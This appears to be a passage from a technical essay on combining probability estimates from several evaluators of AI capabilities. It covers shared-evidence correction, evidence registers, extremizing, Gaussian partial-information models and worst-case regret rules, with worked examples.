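The formula also covers the other two versions of the example. If B saw everything A saw, the shared evidence is all of A's evidence, so the shared odds are 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 cancels A's report and leaves B's 75%. If A and B share nothing, the shared odds are the prior odds. An aggregator who knows the shared odds doesn't need to know the prior separately.

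If A and B both report 70%, the formula gives a combined answer of 70% only if their shared evidence alone would warrant 70%.

Averaging relies on a similar hidden assumption. The average of A's 60% and B's 75% is 67.5%, which is correct only if the shared evidence alone warrants about 68%. Since A has seen all of the shared evidence and reports 60%, A's private evidence would have to count against the claim. That is possible, but an aggregator should have some reason to believe it before averaging.

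Engineers use the same formula to combine estimates from networks of sensors, as Xia, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Event-Triggered Distributed Target Tracking via PRIMEX*. One sensor's reading can reach the same place by several routes, each time as part of a different estimate. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) warns that failing to remove the information these estimates share eventually makes the whole network overconfident, a problem called "rumor propagation" or "data incest". Something similar could happen if a developer's test result reached an aggregator through the developer, an outside reviewer and a government report that relied on both.

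The method works for numerical estimates too. In the earlier example of averages from 6 and 4 test sessions, with 2 in common, the aggregator could extract the equivalent of only 7.2 sessions. But if the aggregator also knows the average of the shared sessions, nothing is lost:

combined estimate = (6 × A's average + 4 × B's average − 2 × shared average) ÷ 8

If A's average is 60, B's is 54 and the shared sessions average 57, the combined estimate is 57.75, which is what someone with all 8 results would have calculated.

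### Three or more evaluators

With three evaluators, the evidence that all three have seen needs separate treatment:

combined odds = (A's odds × B's odds × C's odds × odds from what all three share) ÷ (odds from what A and B share × odds from what A and C share × odds from what B and C share)

Multiplying the three reports together counts the evidence common to all three evaluators three times. Dividing by the factor for the evidence each pair shares then removes it three times, so we have to multiply it back in once.

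Suppose a third evaluator, C, has read the published report and also an internal test result that B saw. That result has a likelihood ratio of 2, which accounts for part of B's private 4. C's own tests have a likelihood ratio of 2 as well, so C's odds are 1/4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 3, or 75%. The evidence that A shares with B, and with C, is just the published report, which warrants odds of 0.75. B and C share the report and the internal result, which together warrant odds of 1.5. The combined odds are:

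(1.5 × 3 × 3 × 0.75) ÷ (0.75 × 0.75 × 1.5) = 12

This is a probability of 92%. If an aggregator removed only the duplicate copies of the published report, the internal result would still count twice, giving odds of 24, or 96%.

Dietrich calls evidence like the internal result "subgroup information", meaning that more than one person has it but not everyone does. He proves that if the underlying items of evidence are conditionally independent, the simple multiplicative rule's independence assumption holds only if there is no subgroup information. The problem can't arise with two people, because anything they share is known to the whole group.

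Dietrich's solution for arbitrary overlaps adds evidence step by step. In our example, A and B together have odds of 6, and C has odds of 3. The evidence C shares with them, the published report and the internal result, warrants odds of 1.5. Adding C therefore gives 6 × 3 ÷ 1.5 = 12, as before. To find the shared term at each step, the full procedure introduces "abstract individuals", imaginary people who know exactly what certain groups share. There are 127 of these for a group of three and more than two billion for a group of five.

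For a yes-or-no claim, the direct formula gives the same answer with far fewer calculations. Xia and colleagues give its general pattern, which multiplies the terms for groups with an odd number of members and divides by the terms for groups with an even number. This still requires a probability for every possible group, counting each individual as a group of one:

| Evaluators | Probabilities required |
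|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,023 |

Each group would have to meet, work out what evidence its members share and agree on a probability. Dietrich accepts that this soon becomes infeasible, but notes that only groups with some evidence of their own need to do it. In his example of a climate change panel, the physicists share some information, as do the biologists and the meteorologists. If no other subgroup has information of its own, a panel of ten needs only 14 probabilities: one from each expert, one from each discipline and one from the whole panel.

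However, someone must first find out which groups share evidence, and questioning every possible group would be just as much work. Dietrich suggests that a planner might know which groups do from the start.

### An evidence register

For AI evaluations, a register could supply this knowledge. It would list each test and document and mark which evaluators had used it. For A, B and C, it might look like this:

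| Item | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published test report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A's tests through the public interface | Yes | No | No |
| Internal test result | No | Yes | Yes |
| Other internal results | No | Yes | No |
| C's own tests | No | No | Yes |

Xia and colleagues use a register of this kind in their tracking system. They assign a different prime number to each source and label each estimate with the product of its sources' primes. The greatest common divisor of two labels then identifies the sources that both estimates used. (A row of ones and zeros does the same job with less arithmetic.)

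The register above shows that the aggregator needs only two shared probabilities, one based on the published report and one based on that report plus the internal result. With the three evaluators' own probabilities, that makes five instead of seven.

The best time to obtain a shared probability is probably before the evaluators see anything else. A and B could read the published report first, record a probability and then begin their separate work. If the aggregator asks later, B has to imagine not knowing the internal results. Someone who has seen only the shared items could also provide the number, but might interpret them differently from A and B. (Asking evaluators to predict one another's reports is another way to get at the shared part.)

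The register should include only items that an evaluator used. It can list a confidential item under a code name, but someone who has seen the item still has to judge how much weight to give it.

When the shared term is unknown, Xia and colleagues approximate it with a weighted geometric average of the two estimates. For A and B with equal weights, the shared odds would be √(1.5 × 3). Dividing 1.5 × 3 by this leaves √(1.5 × 3), or 68%, the same result as the logarithmic pool. Without information about the overlap, then, the method becomes an average again. They found that it remained competitive in simulations of sensors tracking a single target. But people would have to remember and report their sources, which sensors can label automatically.

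### Evidence that is related but not identical

A yes-or-no register can only mark two items as the same or separate, even when they partly overlap. Suppose two teams run the same public benchmark on the same model. Their results can differ because the model may answer differently each time, but a flaw in the questions would affect both.

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much such related reports are worth. In their set-up, two independent sources each produce three reports about a yes-or-no fact. Each report is correct 65% of the time, but reports from the same source may share errors. The table shows how much three agreeing reports from one source are worth as the correlation between their errors increases. The last two columns give the average squared distance from the exact answer, over all the reports from both sources, for a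 rule that counts only the first report from each source and a rule that treats all six as independent.

| Correlation | Worth in independent reports | Probability, from a prior of 50% | Error from counting one | Error from counting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% | 0.045 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 1 | 65% | 0 | 0.030 |

Counting each source once is correct when reports are copies of each other, but it can be worse than ignoring the overlap when they are only loosely related. An aggregator should therefore not treat two results as one just because they came from the same organisation or benchmark.

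This also matters if the aggregator is a language model. Shao and colleagues gave four commercial models the reports and told them how the reports depended on one another. Without further instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave agreeing reports almost exactly the right weight. When told to count only the earliest report from each source, both models complied in all 744 cases where the errors were independent, and their average squared error rose by 0.044. GPT-6 Luna, whose original answers had tended to stay too close to the prior, matched the rule in only 165 of those cases, yet its error fell by 0.014. Whether the instruction helped therefore depended on how the model combined evidence without it. The prompts also stated the degree of dependence, which a real aggregator would seldom know.

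Some dependence between evaluators doesn't come from evidence. If A and B use the same faulty grading software, the register can list the software, but there is no "probability from the software alone" to divide by. The aggregator has to estimate how often the fault would mislead both teams, as in the supra-Bayesian approach. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* makes a similar objection to Morris's multiplicative rule for an aggregator and one expert. The rule doesn't account for the aggregator's beliefs about the dependence between the aggregator and the expert, and calibrating the expert properly requires the difficult modelling that the rule was supposed to avoid. Dividing by a shared term answers this objection only when the dependence comes entirely from identical items. The division also fails for items that are informative only in combination.

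### Different readings of the same report

Now suppose A and B disagree about the strength of the published report, with A giving it a likelihood ratio of 3 and B giving it 6. From the report alone, A would give the claim 43% and B would give it 60%. To reach their final probabilities of 60% and 75%, each must have private evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.

If the aggregator divides by A's shared odds of 0.75, the combined probability is 86%, which depends on B's reading of the published report. If the aggregator divides by B's shared odds of 1.5, it is 75%, which depends on A's reading.

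Dietrich would multiply the two private likelihood ratios and apply the result to a compromise between 43% and 60%. He considers averaging these two figures reasonable because both rest on the same information. Equal weights make sense unless one evaluator is known to interpret that information better. An equal-weight logarithmic pool gives shared odds of 1.06, so the combined odds are 1.06 × 2 × 2 = 4.24, or 81%. A linear pool gives almost the same result.

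The same calculation works when evaluators have different priors. Dietrich prefers to combine the priors with a logarithmic pool because the answer then doesn't depend on whether shared evidence arrives before or after pooling. Suppose two people have priors of 20% and 50%, and both then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Averaging the priors with a linear pool and then updating gives 68%, while updating before averaging gives 65%. The logarithmic pool gives 67% in either order. Under Dietrich's rule, this property also ensures that new evidence has the same effect whether one member of the group sees it or all do.

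Dietrich also considers using a uniform prior or appointing someone to choose one, but finds these options somewhat arbitrary or undemocratic. His solution for subgroup information avoids the issue by assuming that the members of each subgroup agree on what their shared evidence means. He leaves the case where they disagree to future research.

### Small errors in the shared term

The shared probability will be a rough judgement, even if all the evaluators agree on it. With two evaluators, the formula divides by the shared odds once, so a small error does little harm. If ten evaluators have all read the same report and have nothing else in common, the formula divides by those odds nine times, which compounds the error.

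The next table shows the effect of a three-point error when the correct shared probability is 43%. The two evaluators are A and B. For the group of ten, the private evidence brings the correct combined answer to 50%.

| Shared probability used | Answer for two evaluators | Answer for ten evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 87% | 74% |
| 43% | 86% | 50% |
| 46% | 84% | 24% |

It is easy to be off by three points when judging how strong the evidence in a test report is. That error hardly matters for A and B, but for the group of ten it could change whether the model appears more likely than not to have the capability.

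## Estimating overlap, and moving averages towards 0 or 1

Dividing by the shared odds works only if somebody can say what probability the shared evidence alone would warrant. Often an aggregator has a set of probabilities and little idea which documents they were based on. Aggregators commonly respond by averaging the probabilities and then moving the result towards 0% or 100%, to make up for the private evidence that averaging loses. A more ambitious approach uses the pattern of the probabilities to estimate how much the evaluators' evidence overlaps.

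### Extremizing

Extremizing, the correction that improved the Good Judgment Project's averages, usually means raising the pooled odds to a power:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)^factor

A factor of 1 changes nothing. A factor of 2 moves 70% to about 84%, and 30% to about 16%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why moving an average towards 0 or 1 tends to help. One reason is random error. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so a forecaster who should say 95% has much more room to err downwards than upwards. Suppose three forecasters with the same evidence should all say 95%, but report 80%, 95% and 99%. Their average is 91%. The median and the logarithmic pool are both still 95%, so this reason applies mainly to plain averages of probabilities.

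The other reason is that forecasters have different information, and the median and the logarithmic pool, like a plain average, fail to use some of it.

Moving towards the nearer end of the scale can be a mistake, however. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have found evidence for rain, so the aggregator should move the forecast up, even though 0% is nearer. The push should be away from the prior:

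extremized odds = prior odds × (pooled odds ÷ prior odds)^factor

With a factor of 2, this moves the rain forecast to 42%, while the first formula moves it to 16%. Satopää and Ungar's definition also works for quantities such as economic growth, which have no 0% or 100% to move towards.

Choosing a factor in the second formula amounts to guessing how much the evaluators' evidence overlaps. Evaluators A and B had a prior of 20% and a logarithmic pool of 68%. A factor of 2 gives 95%, the right answer if their evidence is disjoint and conditionally independent. The 86% for the overlapping version needs a factor of about 1.5, and the 75% for the nested version needs about 1.2.

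*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the objection that the factor is an extra parameter that somebody has to choose. A factor that would have worked best on past questions may not suit the next one. (Neyman and Roughgarden derive a factor from a worst-case argument instead of fitting it to data.)

Sometimes the average is already too extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when an aggregator should "anti-extremize", or make the combined forecast less extreme than the average. An obvious case is when overconfident forecasters have the same evidence. If they all give 90% to claims that prove true 70% of the time, extremizing increases the error.

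### A pool of small signals

Satopää and colleagues, who devised the coin-basket example, developed the Gaussian partial-information model to explain how much to extremize. The model starts from a large pool of small, independent signals, each counting for or against the claim. The claim is true if the signals add up to more than zero. Their total is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so the prior is 50%.

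Each evaluator sees the sum of some of the signals. Her share of the pool is the fraction of the total variance that comes from the signals she sees. If A's share is a, then A's sum, X, has a variance of a. The signals A hasn't seen add up to a normal variable with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − a, and the claim is true unless they outweigh what A has seen. A calibrated evaluator therefore reports:

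A's probability = Φ(X ÷ √(1 − a))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The number inside the brackets is the report's probit score. A probability of 50% has a probit score of 0, and 70% has a score of 0.524.

An evaluator who sees none of the evidence always reports 50%, and one who sees nearly all of it almost always reports close to 0% or 100%.

An aggregator who knows A's share can work backwards from the report to the sum:

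X = probit score × √(1 − a)

Now suppose B has a share of b, and A and B have both seen signals that make up a fraction c of the pool. This overlap is the covariance of their two sums. The sums and the total are jointly normal, so the aggregator can use the standard formula for predicting one normal variable from others:

A's weight = b(a − c) ÷ (ab − c²)

B's weight = a(b − c) ÷ (ab − c²)

predicted total = A's weight × A's sum + B's weight × B's sum

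The two reports together account for part of the variance of the total:

V = A's weight × a + B's weight × b

The remaining variance is 1 − V, so the best answer from the reports is:

Φ(predicted total ÷ √(1 − V))

With more evaluators, the weights come from multiplying the inverse of the covariance matrix of their sums by the list of their shares.

If B has seen everything A has, the overlap is all of A's share, so c = a. A's weight is zero, B's weight is 1, and V equals b. The formula therefore returns B's report, however far A's report is from it, as it should when the evidence is nested.

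### Two reports of 70%

Suppose A and B each hold 40% of the pool and both report 70%. Each must have seen a sum of 0.524 × √0.6 = 0.406.

If the overlap is 20% of the pool, which is half of what each evaluator has seen, both weights are 2/3. The predicted total is 2/3 × (0.406 + 0.406) = 0.542, and V is 0.533. Dividing 0.542 by √0.467 gives 0.793, which corresponds to a probability of 79%.

| Overlap, as a fraction of the pool | Best answer |
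|---|---|
| 40% (complete) | 70% |
| 30% | 74% |
| 20% | 79% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 0% | 97% |

The last answer is higher than the 84% that Dietrich's rule gave for two members with separate evidence who each moved from 50% to 70%, because the two calculations mean different things by separate evidence. Dietrich's rule assumes conditional independence, whereas the signals in the pool are independent before we know whether the claim is true. If A and B each hold 40% of the pool and share none of it, they have seen 80% of the signals that decide whether the claim is true, and the remaining 20% are unlikely to outweigh those. If they each held 5% with no overlap, two reports of 70% would combine to about 86%, much closer to Dietrich's answer.

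An aggregator therefore has to estimate what share of the evidence each evaluator has seen, as well as how much their evidence overlaps. That share is harder to interpret for an AI capability than for an election. We can ask which documents two evaluators both read, but it is much less clear what fraction they have seen of everything that determines whether a model can do a task.

In a follow-up, Satopää and colleagues replace the threshold of zero, above which the total makes the claim true, with one the aggregator can set to match any prior, not just 50%. With a prior of 20%, shares of 40% each and an overlap of 20%, A's 60% and B's 75% combine to about 87%. With no overlap, they would combine to more than 99.9%, compared with 95% under conditional independence.

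### Why a small step usually helps

Using the model, Satopää and colleagues divide the probit score of the full-evidence answer by the average of the evaluators' probit scores. (Converted back into a probability, this average is usually very close to the logarithmic pool.) If the ratio is above 1, the average isn't extreme enough.

The ratio varies from case to case, even when the shares and overlap stay the same. They prove that it follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very long tails, and that its median is above 1 whenever the evaluators have unequal shares. So a small step away from 50% brings the average closer to the full-evidence answer more than half the time. The same can be true with equal shares, as in the example with 20% overlap.

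For example, suppose A has seen 20% of the pool and B has seen 40%, including everything A has seen. The median ratio is then about 1.28, and the average needs extremizing in about 70% of cases. In the other 30%, even slight extremizing makes it worse. If A reports 80% and B reports 60%, averaging their probit scores gives 71%, but the right answer is B's 60%, so extremizing would move the average further from it.

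The theorem also covers only the direction of a small step. An aggregator who moves in the right direction can still overshoot. Because of the long tails, the ideal factor may also differ greatly from one case to the next.

Based on the model, Satopää and colleagues expect the amount of extremizing to increase with the number and diversity of forecasters, and to decrease when forecasters collaborate or share sources. The Good Judgment Project's data fit this expectation. The averages of teams of "superforecasters", the top performers from the previous year, often needed little or no extremizing. Team members were well informed and had worked together, so each forecast already reflected most of what the team knew.

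### Estimating overlap from many questions

If the same evaluators judge many questions, the aggregator can estimate their shares from their reports. When every question has a prior of 50%, an evaluator with a 40% share has probit scores with a variance of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67, so the aggregator can measure the variance and work back to the share. It can estimate the overlap between two evaluators from how closely their reports move together across questions.

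This doesn't require knowing which claims turned out to be true. If an evaluator is calibrated, the covariance between her reports and the truth equals the variance of her reports, so the aggregator can calculate that covariance from her reports alone.

The estimates must also be coherent, meaning they describe a possible division of the pool. If two evaluators each hold 60%, they must share at least 20%, because their shares add to 120%. Groups of three create less obvious constraints. Suppose A, B and C each hold 40% of the pool, A and B share 30%, and B and C share 30%. Then A and C must share at least 20%, because each has seen three-quarters of B's signals. Estimates from only a few questions can easily violate these constraints.

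Satopää and colleagues start with the raw variances and covariances and find the nearest set of estimates that passes a test of coherence. The test is slightly looser than requiring the estimates to match some division of a pool, and it allows negative overlaps, which could arise if two forecasters polled groups of voters who usually oppose each other. They also constrain the matrix to limit how much small errors in the estimates can distort the weights. To decide how strict to be, they treat each forecaster's reports in turn as unknown and check how well the others' reports predict them.

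The method can badly misestimate the evaluators' shares if they aren't calibrated. Suppose an evaluator who holds 40% of the pool is overconfident and doubles all her probit scores. Their variance quadruples to 2.67, and the aggregator concludes that she holds 73%. Without outcomes, the aggregator can't distinguish overconfidence from knowledge.

### Estimating overlap from one question

An aggregator with only one question can assume that all evaluators have equal shares and every pair has the same overlap. In this symmetric version, reports far from 50% suggest large shares, and reports close to each other suggest a large overlap. With two dozen evaluators, that may be enough to estimate both the share and the overlap. With only two, similar reports are weak evidence of overlap, just as two forecasters' matching reports of 2/3 barely showed whether they had watched the same coin flip.

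Ernst, Pemantle and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian aggregation of two forecasts in the partial information framework*, avoid having to estimate the overlap. They assume that each of two forecasters holds half the pool of evidence, which makes every report from 0% to 100% equally likely. Before seeing the reports, they treat every overlap from none to complete as equally likely. They then use the reports to update these probabilities, and average the best answers for all the possible overlaps, weighted by the updated probabilities.

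The result is a short formula. If the two reports add up to at least 100%, it is equivalent to:

combined probability = 1 − (1 − higher report) ÷ (2 × lower report)

If the reports add up to less than 100%, the combined probability is the lower report divided by twice the difference between 1 and the higher report. Ernst and colleagues compare their method with several others for reports of 60% and 80%:

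| Method | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.0% |
| Average of probit scores | 70.8% |
| Gaussian model, with half of each share overlapping | 81.4% |
| Ernst and colleagues' formula | 83.3% |
| Conditionally independent evidence, prior of 50% | 85.7% |

Ernst and colleagues think almost anyone in the field would choose an answer between the first and last of these. They describe the choice within that range as practical rather than mathematical.

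The formula is easy to use, but it can't be applied directly to A's 60% and B's 75%, because it assumes a prior of 50%. It also assumes that the two forecasters are equally well informed, so it doesn't return the better-informed forecaster's estimate when the evidence is nested. If A reports 80% and B reports 60%, the formula gives 83% even if B has seen everything A has. Ernst and colleagues did not know whether a similar formula exists for three or more forecasters.

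The model's answer also depends on the assumption that each forecaster has seen half the pool. If the overlap is zero, together they have seen the whole pool, and the answer is always 0% or 100%. Someone who thinks that two evaluators have seen only a small part of what matters should want a less extreme formula.

### Tests on forecasts of world events

Satopää and colleagues tested both the one-question and many-question versions on data from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. The questions included whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a certain date.

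The test of the symmetric, one-question version used 123 events and 44 superforecasters. Between 17 and 34 of them had given a probability for each event. The aggregator treated each event separately and learned nothing from the outcomes of the others. The preprint by Satopää and colleagues gives these average squared errors:

| Method | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Same probability for every event (the overall rate, 19%) | 0.152 |
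| Plain average | 0.132 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.128 |
| Average of probit scores | 0.128 |
| Gaussian model | 0.123 |

The model's error was about 7% lower than the plain average's and 4% lower than the logarithmic pool's. These gains are modest, and only 23 of the events occurred, so a few unusual events could have affected the result. Satopää and colleagues present the comparison as a demonstration rather than a thorough evaluation.

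In the follow-up's more demanding many-question test, Satopää and colleagues estimated a separate share for each of the project's 100 most active forecasters and a separate overlap for each pair. They took forecasts from three periods before the expected end of each question, then repeatedly drew random groups of 5 to 65 forecasters and combined their forecasts.

| Days before expected end | Events | Missing forecasts | Reduction in error compared with logarithmic pool |
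|---|---|---|---|
| 90–120 | 49 | 51% | 2% |
| 60–90 | 56 | 46% | 17% |
| 30–60 | 60 | 42% | 21% |

These reductions are in the square root of the squared error. In squared error itself, the last reduction would be well over a third. Satopää and colleagues suggest that the advantage grew as the end approached because there were more data, the forecasters were probably better calibrated, and some had acquired useful private information. Earlier, much of the disagreement may have been noise, which averaging is good at reducing.

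The estimated shares were also plausible. Superforecasters averaged 80%, compared with 50% for members of ordinary teams and 47% for people who worked alone, even though the model had no data on group membership. Superforecasters had earned their status through accurate forecasts, so their high estimated share is less likely to reflect overconfidence rather than knowledge.

The averages improved little beyond about 30 forecasters, while the model kept improving up to 65. In the study where students guessed people's weights from photographs, the model was more accurate than the average only when it had more than 10 guesses of each weight. Its advantage was small, at most about a pound when typical errors were about 21 pounds, probably because all the students had seen the same pictures.

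These tests are encouraging for large groups with varied information. They provide much less evidence about groups of two to five, the usual number of evaluators for an AI model.

### Separating noise from information

The Gaussian model doesn't account for random mistakes. The later bias-information-noise model separates systematic bias, information and noise as influences on a forecaster's accuracy. Information is the part of the variation in her reports that is related to what happens, and noise is the rest of that variation.

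*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) uses this model to compare ways of combining probability forecasts, including averages, prediction markets and Bayesian methods. It finds that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and Bayesian methods also reduce bias and extract more information from the group.

Satopää's *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions* applies the distinction between information and noise to a single question. The method treats disagreement between forecasters as noise when it exceeds what different evidence could explain. The coherence rules suggest why this is possible. Two calibrated forecasters who each hold 90% of the pool must share at least 80% of it, so they should almost never be confident in opposite directions. If one reports 2% and the other 98%,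 at least one has probably made a mistake, and the aggregator shouldn't treat both reports as strong evidence.

The method needs no past outcomes and no settings from the user. On probability forecasts from a four-year tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, it had a lower squared error than simple averaging. Like the other one-question methods, it must estimate noise from the spread of the reports, which provides very little information when there are only two or three.

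### Are there enough questions about AI capabilities?

Fitting an extremizing factor requires questions with known answers. Estimating shares and overlaps requires the same evaluators' judgements on many questions. The correct answers can remain unknown if the evaluators are calibrated, but checking their calibration requires known answers.

To see how many questions might be necessary, suppose A and B each hold 40% of the pool, the aggregator knows this, and the true overlap is 20%. The aggregator estimates the overlap from the correlation between the sums the evaluators saw on past questions. The table shows the 95% interval that sampling error alone would typically leave around an estimate that happened to be exactly right, and what that range would mean for two new reports of 70%.

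| Past questions | Plausible overlap | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% to 34% | 72% to 97% |
| 30 | 7% to 29% | 74% to 89% |
| 60 | 11% to 27% | 75% to 85% |
| 200 | 16% to 24% | 76% to 82% |

Ten questions are almost useless for this purpose. The range would still be wide even if the UK's AI Security Institute and every developer had given a probability for the same capability for each of the 30 models the institute assessed. In practice, the developers differ from model to model, most verdicts are in words rather than probabilities, and nobody may ever learn whether some of the dangerous capabilities were present.

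Simulation results are more encouraging. With 20 forecasters and as few as five questions, Satopää and colleagues found that their method was more accurate than the average. However, they generated the data from the Gaussian model itself, with calibrated forecasters whose shares stayed the same throughout.

Shares are unlikely to stay the same in AI evaluations, because evaluators' access changes from one model to the next. The aggregator would have to group past questions by the access each evaluator had, leaving even fewer questions in each group.

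Organisers could create more questions by asking evaluators to predict a model's results on dozens of tasks before anyone runs them. This would test calibration quickly and cheaply. But sixty tasks for one model provide less evidence than sixty unrelated questions, because a model that is better than expected will tend to do well on many of them. The evaluators' overlap on easily tested tasks might also differ from their overlap on dangerous ones, where a developer is more likely to keep its results secret.

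Estimating a single extremizing factor takes less data than estimating a full set of overlaps, which for ten evaluators consists of 10 shares and 45 pairs. But a factor taken from the forecasting tournaments may be too large for reviewers of a developer's risk report. The tournament crowds mostly relied on different sources, while these reviewers have often read little besides the report. If B has seen everything A has, a factor of 2 would turn their 60% and 75% into 95%, when the right answer is 75%.

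## Rules with worst-case guarantees

An aggregator often has no past questions from which to choose an extremizing factor or estimate how much the evaluators' evidence overlaps. Arieli and colleagues had this problem when planning a weekend in Tel Aviv. Three reputable weather services put the chance of rain at 60%, 77% and 90%, but knowing that the services were reputable didn't help with combining their numbers.

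Arieli and colleagues looked for rules that use only the evaluators' reports. In their basic model, two calibrated evaluators start from the same prior, see different evidence and each report a probability. The aggregator knows neither the prior nor who saw what, and has no record of earlier forecasts. No rule can be right in every situation, so they judged each rule by the situation in which it does worst.

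### What regret measures

The regret of a rule is its expected extra squared error compared with the full-evidence answer, in the worst case for that rule. The worst case is the combination of prior and possible evidence for the evaluators that makes this extra error largest.

An aggregator who always answers 50% has a regret of 0.25, since the full-evidence answer can't be more than 50 points away. A rule that always missed the full-evidence answer by 25 points would have a regret of 0.0625, and one that always missed it by 15 points, 0.0225.

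The opponent can choose only situations consistent with what the aggregator already knows about the evidence. For example, if the aggregator knows that the evidence is nested, the opponent can choose only situations with nested evidence.

### One evaluator has seen everything, but which?

Suppose the aggregator knows that one of two evaluators has seen all the evidence the other has, but doesn't know which one. The full-evidence answer is then the better-informed evaluator's report.

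Averaging does worst when one evaluator knows nothing and the other knows the truth. With a prior of 50%, the first always reports 50% and the second reports 0% or 100%. The average is 25% or 75%, which is always 25 points off, so the regret is 0.0625.

Always following the report further from 50% has an even worse worst case than averaging, although a similar principle did well in Weatherson's third marble game. The rule is motivated by cases where one evaluator is certain, since the aggregator should then follow that evaluator. But suppose the less-informed evaluator reports 20% or 80%, equally often. When she reports 20%, the better-informed evaluator reports 0% five times out of seven and 70% the other two times. When she reports 80%, he reports 100% or 30% with the same frequencies. So two times out of seven, the aggregator sees 20% and 70%, or 80% and 30%, follows the less-informed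 evaluator and ends up 50 points away from the better-informed report. The expected extra error is 2/7 × 0.25, or about 0.071.

The precision rule of Arieli and colleagues is a compromise. It gives the more extreme report more weight, but not all of it. They define the precision of a report p as:

precision = 1 ÷ [p × (1 − p)]

A report's precision is 4 at 50%, about 11 at 90% and about 101 at 99%. The weights are proportional to the precisions if the two reports are within 40 percentage points of each other, and to the square roots of the precisions if they are further apart. A report of 0% or 100% determines the combined estimate by itself.

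The regret of this rule is (5√5 − 11)/8, or about 0.0225. To prove that no rule can do better, Arieli and colleagues describe a situation in which every rule has at least this much regret. A coin toss decides which evaluator is better informed. The less-informed evaluator reports 19% or 81%, equally often. When she reports 19%, the better-informed evaluator reports 0% about 76% of the time and 81% the rest of the time. When she reports 81%, he reports 100% about 76% of the time and 19% the rest of the time.

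About 24% of the time, the aggregator therefore receives one report of 19% and one of 81%, with no way to tell which to believe. The best answer is 50%, which misses by 31 points. With less rounded figures, the expected extra error is 0.236 × 0.309², or 0.0225. If the opponent moved the 19% and 81% closer to 50%, these ties would be more common but each would add less error. Moving them further apart would have the opposite effect.

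### Separate evidence and an unknown prior

If the evidence is conditionally independent, an aggregator who knows the prior can multiply the two reported odds and divide by the prior odds, with zero regret. An aggregator who doesn't know the prior has to guess it, and the average-prior rule guesses the average of the two reports.

The rule's regret is 0.0260. In the worst case, the prior is 12% and one evaluator learns nothing, so she reports 12%. The other reports about 75% around 16% of the time and 0% otherwise. When he reports 75%, that is the right answer, but the rule takes 43% as the prior instead of 12% and gives 34%.

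No rule can guarantee a regret below 0.0225. This is the same figure as for nested evidence, but here the difficulty is that the same reports can require different answers depending on the prior. Suppose both evaluators report 50%. If the prior was 19%, both found evidence for the claim, and the right answer is 81%. If the prior was 81%, both found evidence against it, and the right answer is 19%.

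Researchers have since almost closed the gap between 0.0260 and 0.0225. Arieli and colleagues themselves got to 0.0250 by adjusting the guessed prior slightly, a change they describe as non-intuitive. Chen and colleagues report that Guo and colleagues reached 0.0226 in 2025 with a rule that comes out of a numerical procedure. They then match it with a simple formula:

combined odds = (A's odds × B's odds)^0.5168

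With an exponent of 0.5, this would be the equal-weight logarithmic pool. The nearly optimal rule is therefore a standard average of log-odds, moved about 3% further from zero.

| Evidence | Rule | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Nested | Plain average | 0.0625 |
| Nested | More extreme report | At least 0.0714 |
| Nested | Precision rule | 0.0225 (best possible) |
| Conditionally independent | Plain average | 0.0625 |
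| Conditionally independent | Average-prior rule | 0.0260 |
| Conditionally independent | Chen and colleagues' formula | 0.0226 (limit 0.0225) |

These figures apply when the evidence is about whether a claim is true or false. If the evidence bears only on a hidden chance, such as the chance of rain, the average-prior rule's regret rises to 0.0311. Chen and colleagues' formula has a lower regret of 0.0255 with an exponent of 0.585, and they prove that no rule can get below 0.0234. For nested evidence, the distinction makes no difference, because the right answer is still the better-informed evaluator's report.

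### Two rules with one formula

Arieli and colleagues designed the precision rule for nested evidence and the average-prior rule for conditionally independent evidence. But the two rules are the same when the reports are within 40 points of each other.

Call the reports a and b. The precision-weighted average is:

[1/(1 − a) + 1/(1 − b)] ÷ [1/(a(1 − a)) + 1/(b(1 − b))]

Multiplying the top and bottom by ab(1 − a)(1 − b) gives:

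ab(2 − a − b) ÷ [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)]

The average-prior rule, with a guessed prior of m = (a + b)/2, is:

ab(1 − m) ÷ [ab(1 − m) + (1 − a)(1 − b)m]

If we double the numerator and denominator, the numerator becomes ab(2 − a − b), as before, and the denominator becomes ab(2 − a − b) + (1 − a)(1 − b)(a + b). When we multiply out the denominator, the terms containing ab cancel. This leaves a + b − a² − b², which is a(1 − a) + b(1 − b), so the formulas are identical.

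By similar algebra, the square-root weights produce the equal-weight logarithmic pool when reports are more than 40 points apart. Much the same calculation is therefore close to optimal whether the evidence is nested or conditionally independent, so an aggregator who doesn't know which it is loses little.

For evaluator A's 60% and evaluator B's 75%, the shared formula gives:

0.45 × 0.65 ÷ (0.24 + 0.1875) = 68.4%

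This is barely higher than the plain average of 67.5%, and well below the correct answers, which range from 75% for nested evidence to 95% for disjoint evidence. It is too low because the guessed prior is 67.5%, whereas both evaluators actually started at 20% and moved up. With a prior of 67.5%, A's 60% counts as evidence against the claim and B's 75% as evidence for it, and the two nearly cancel.

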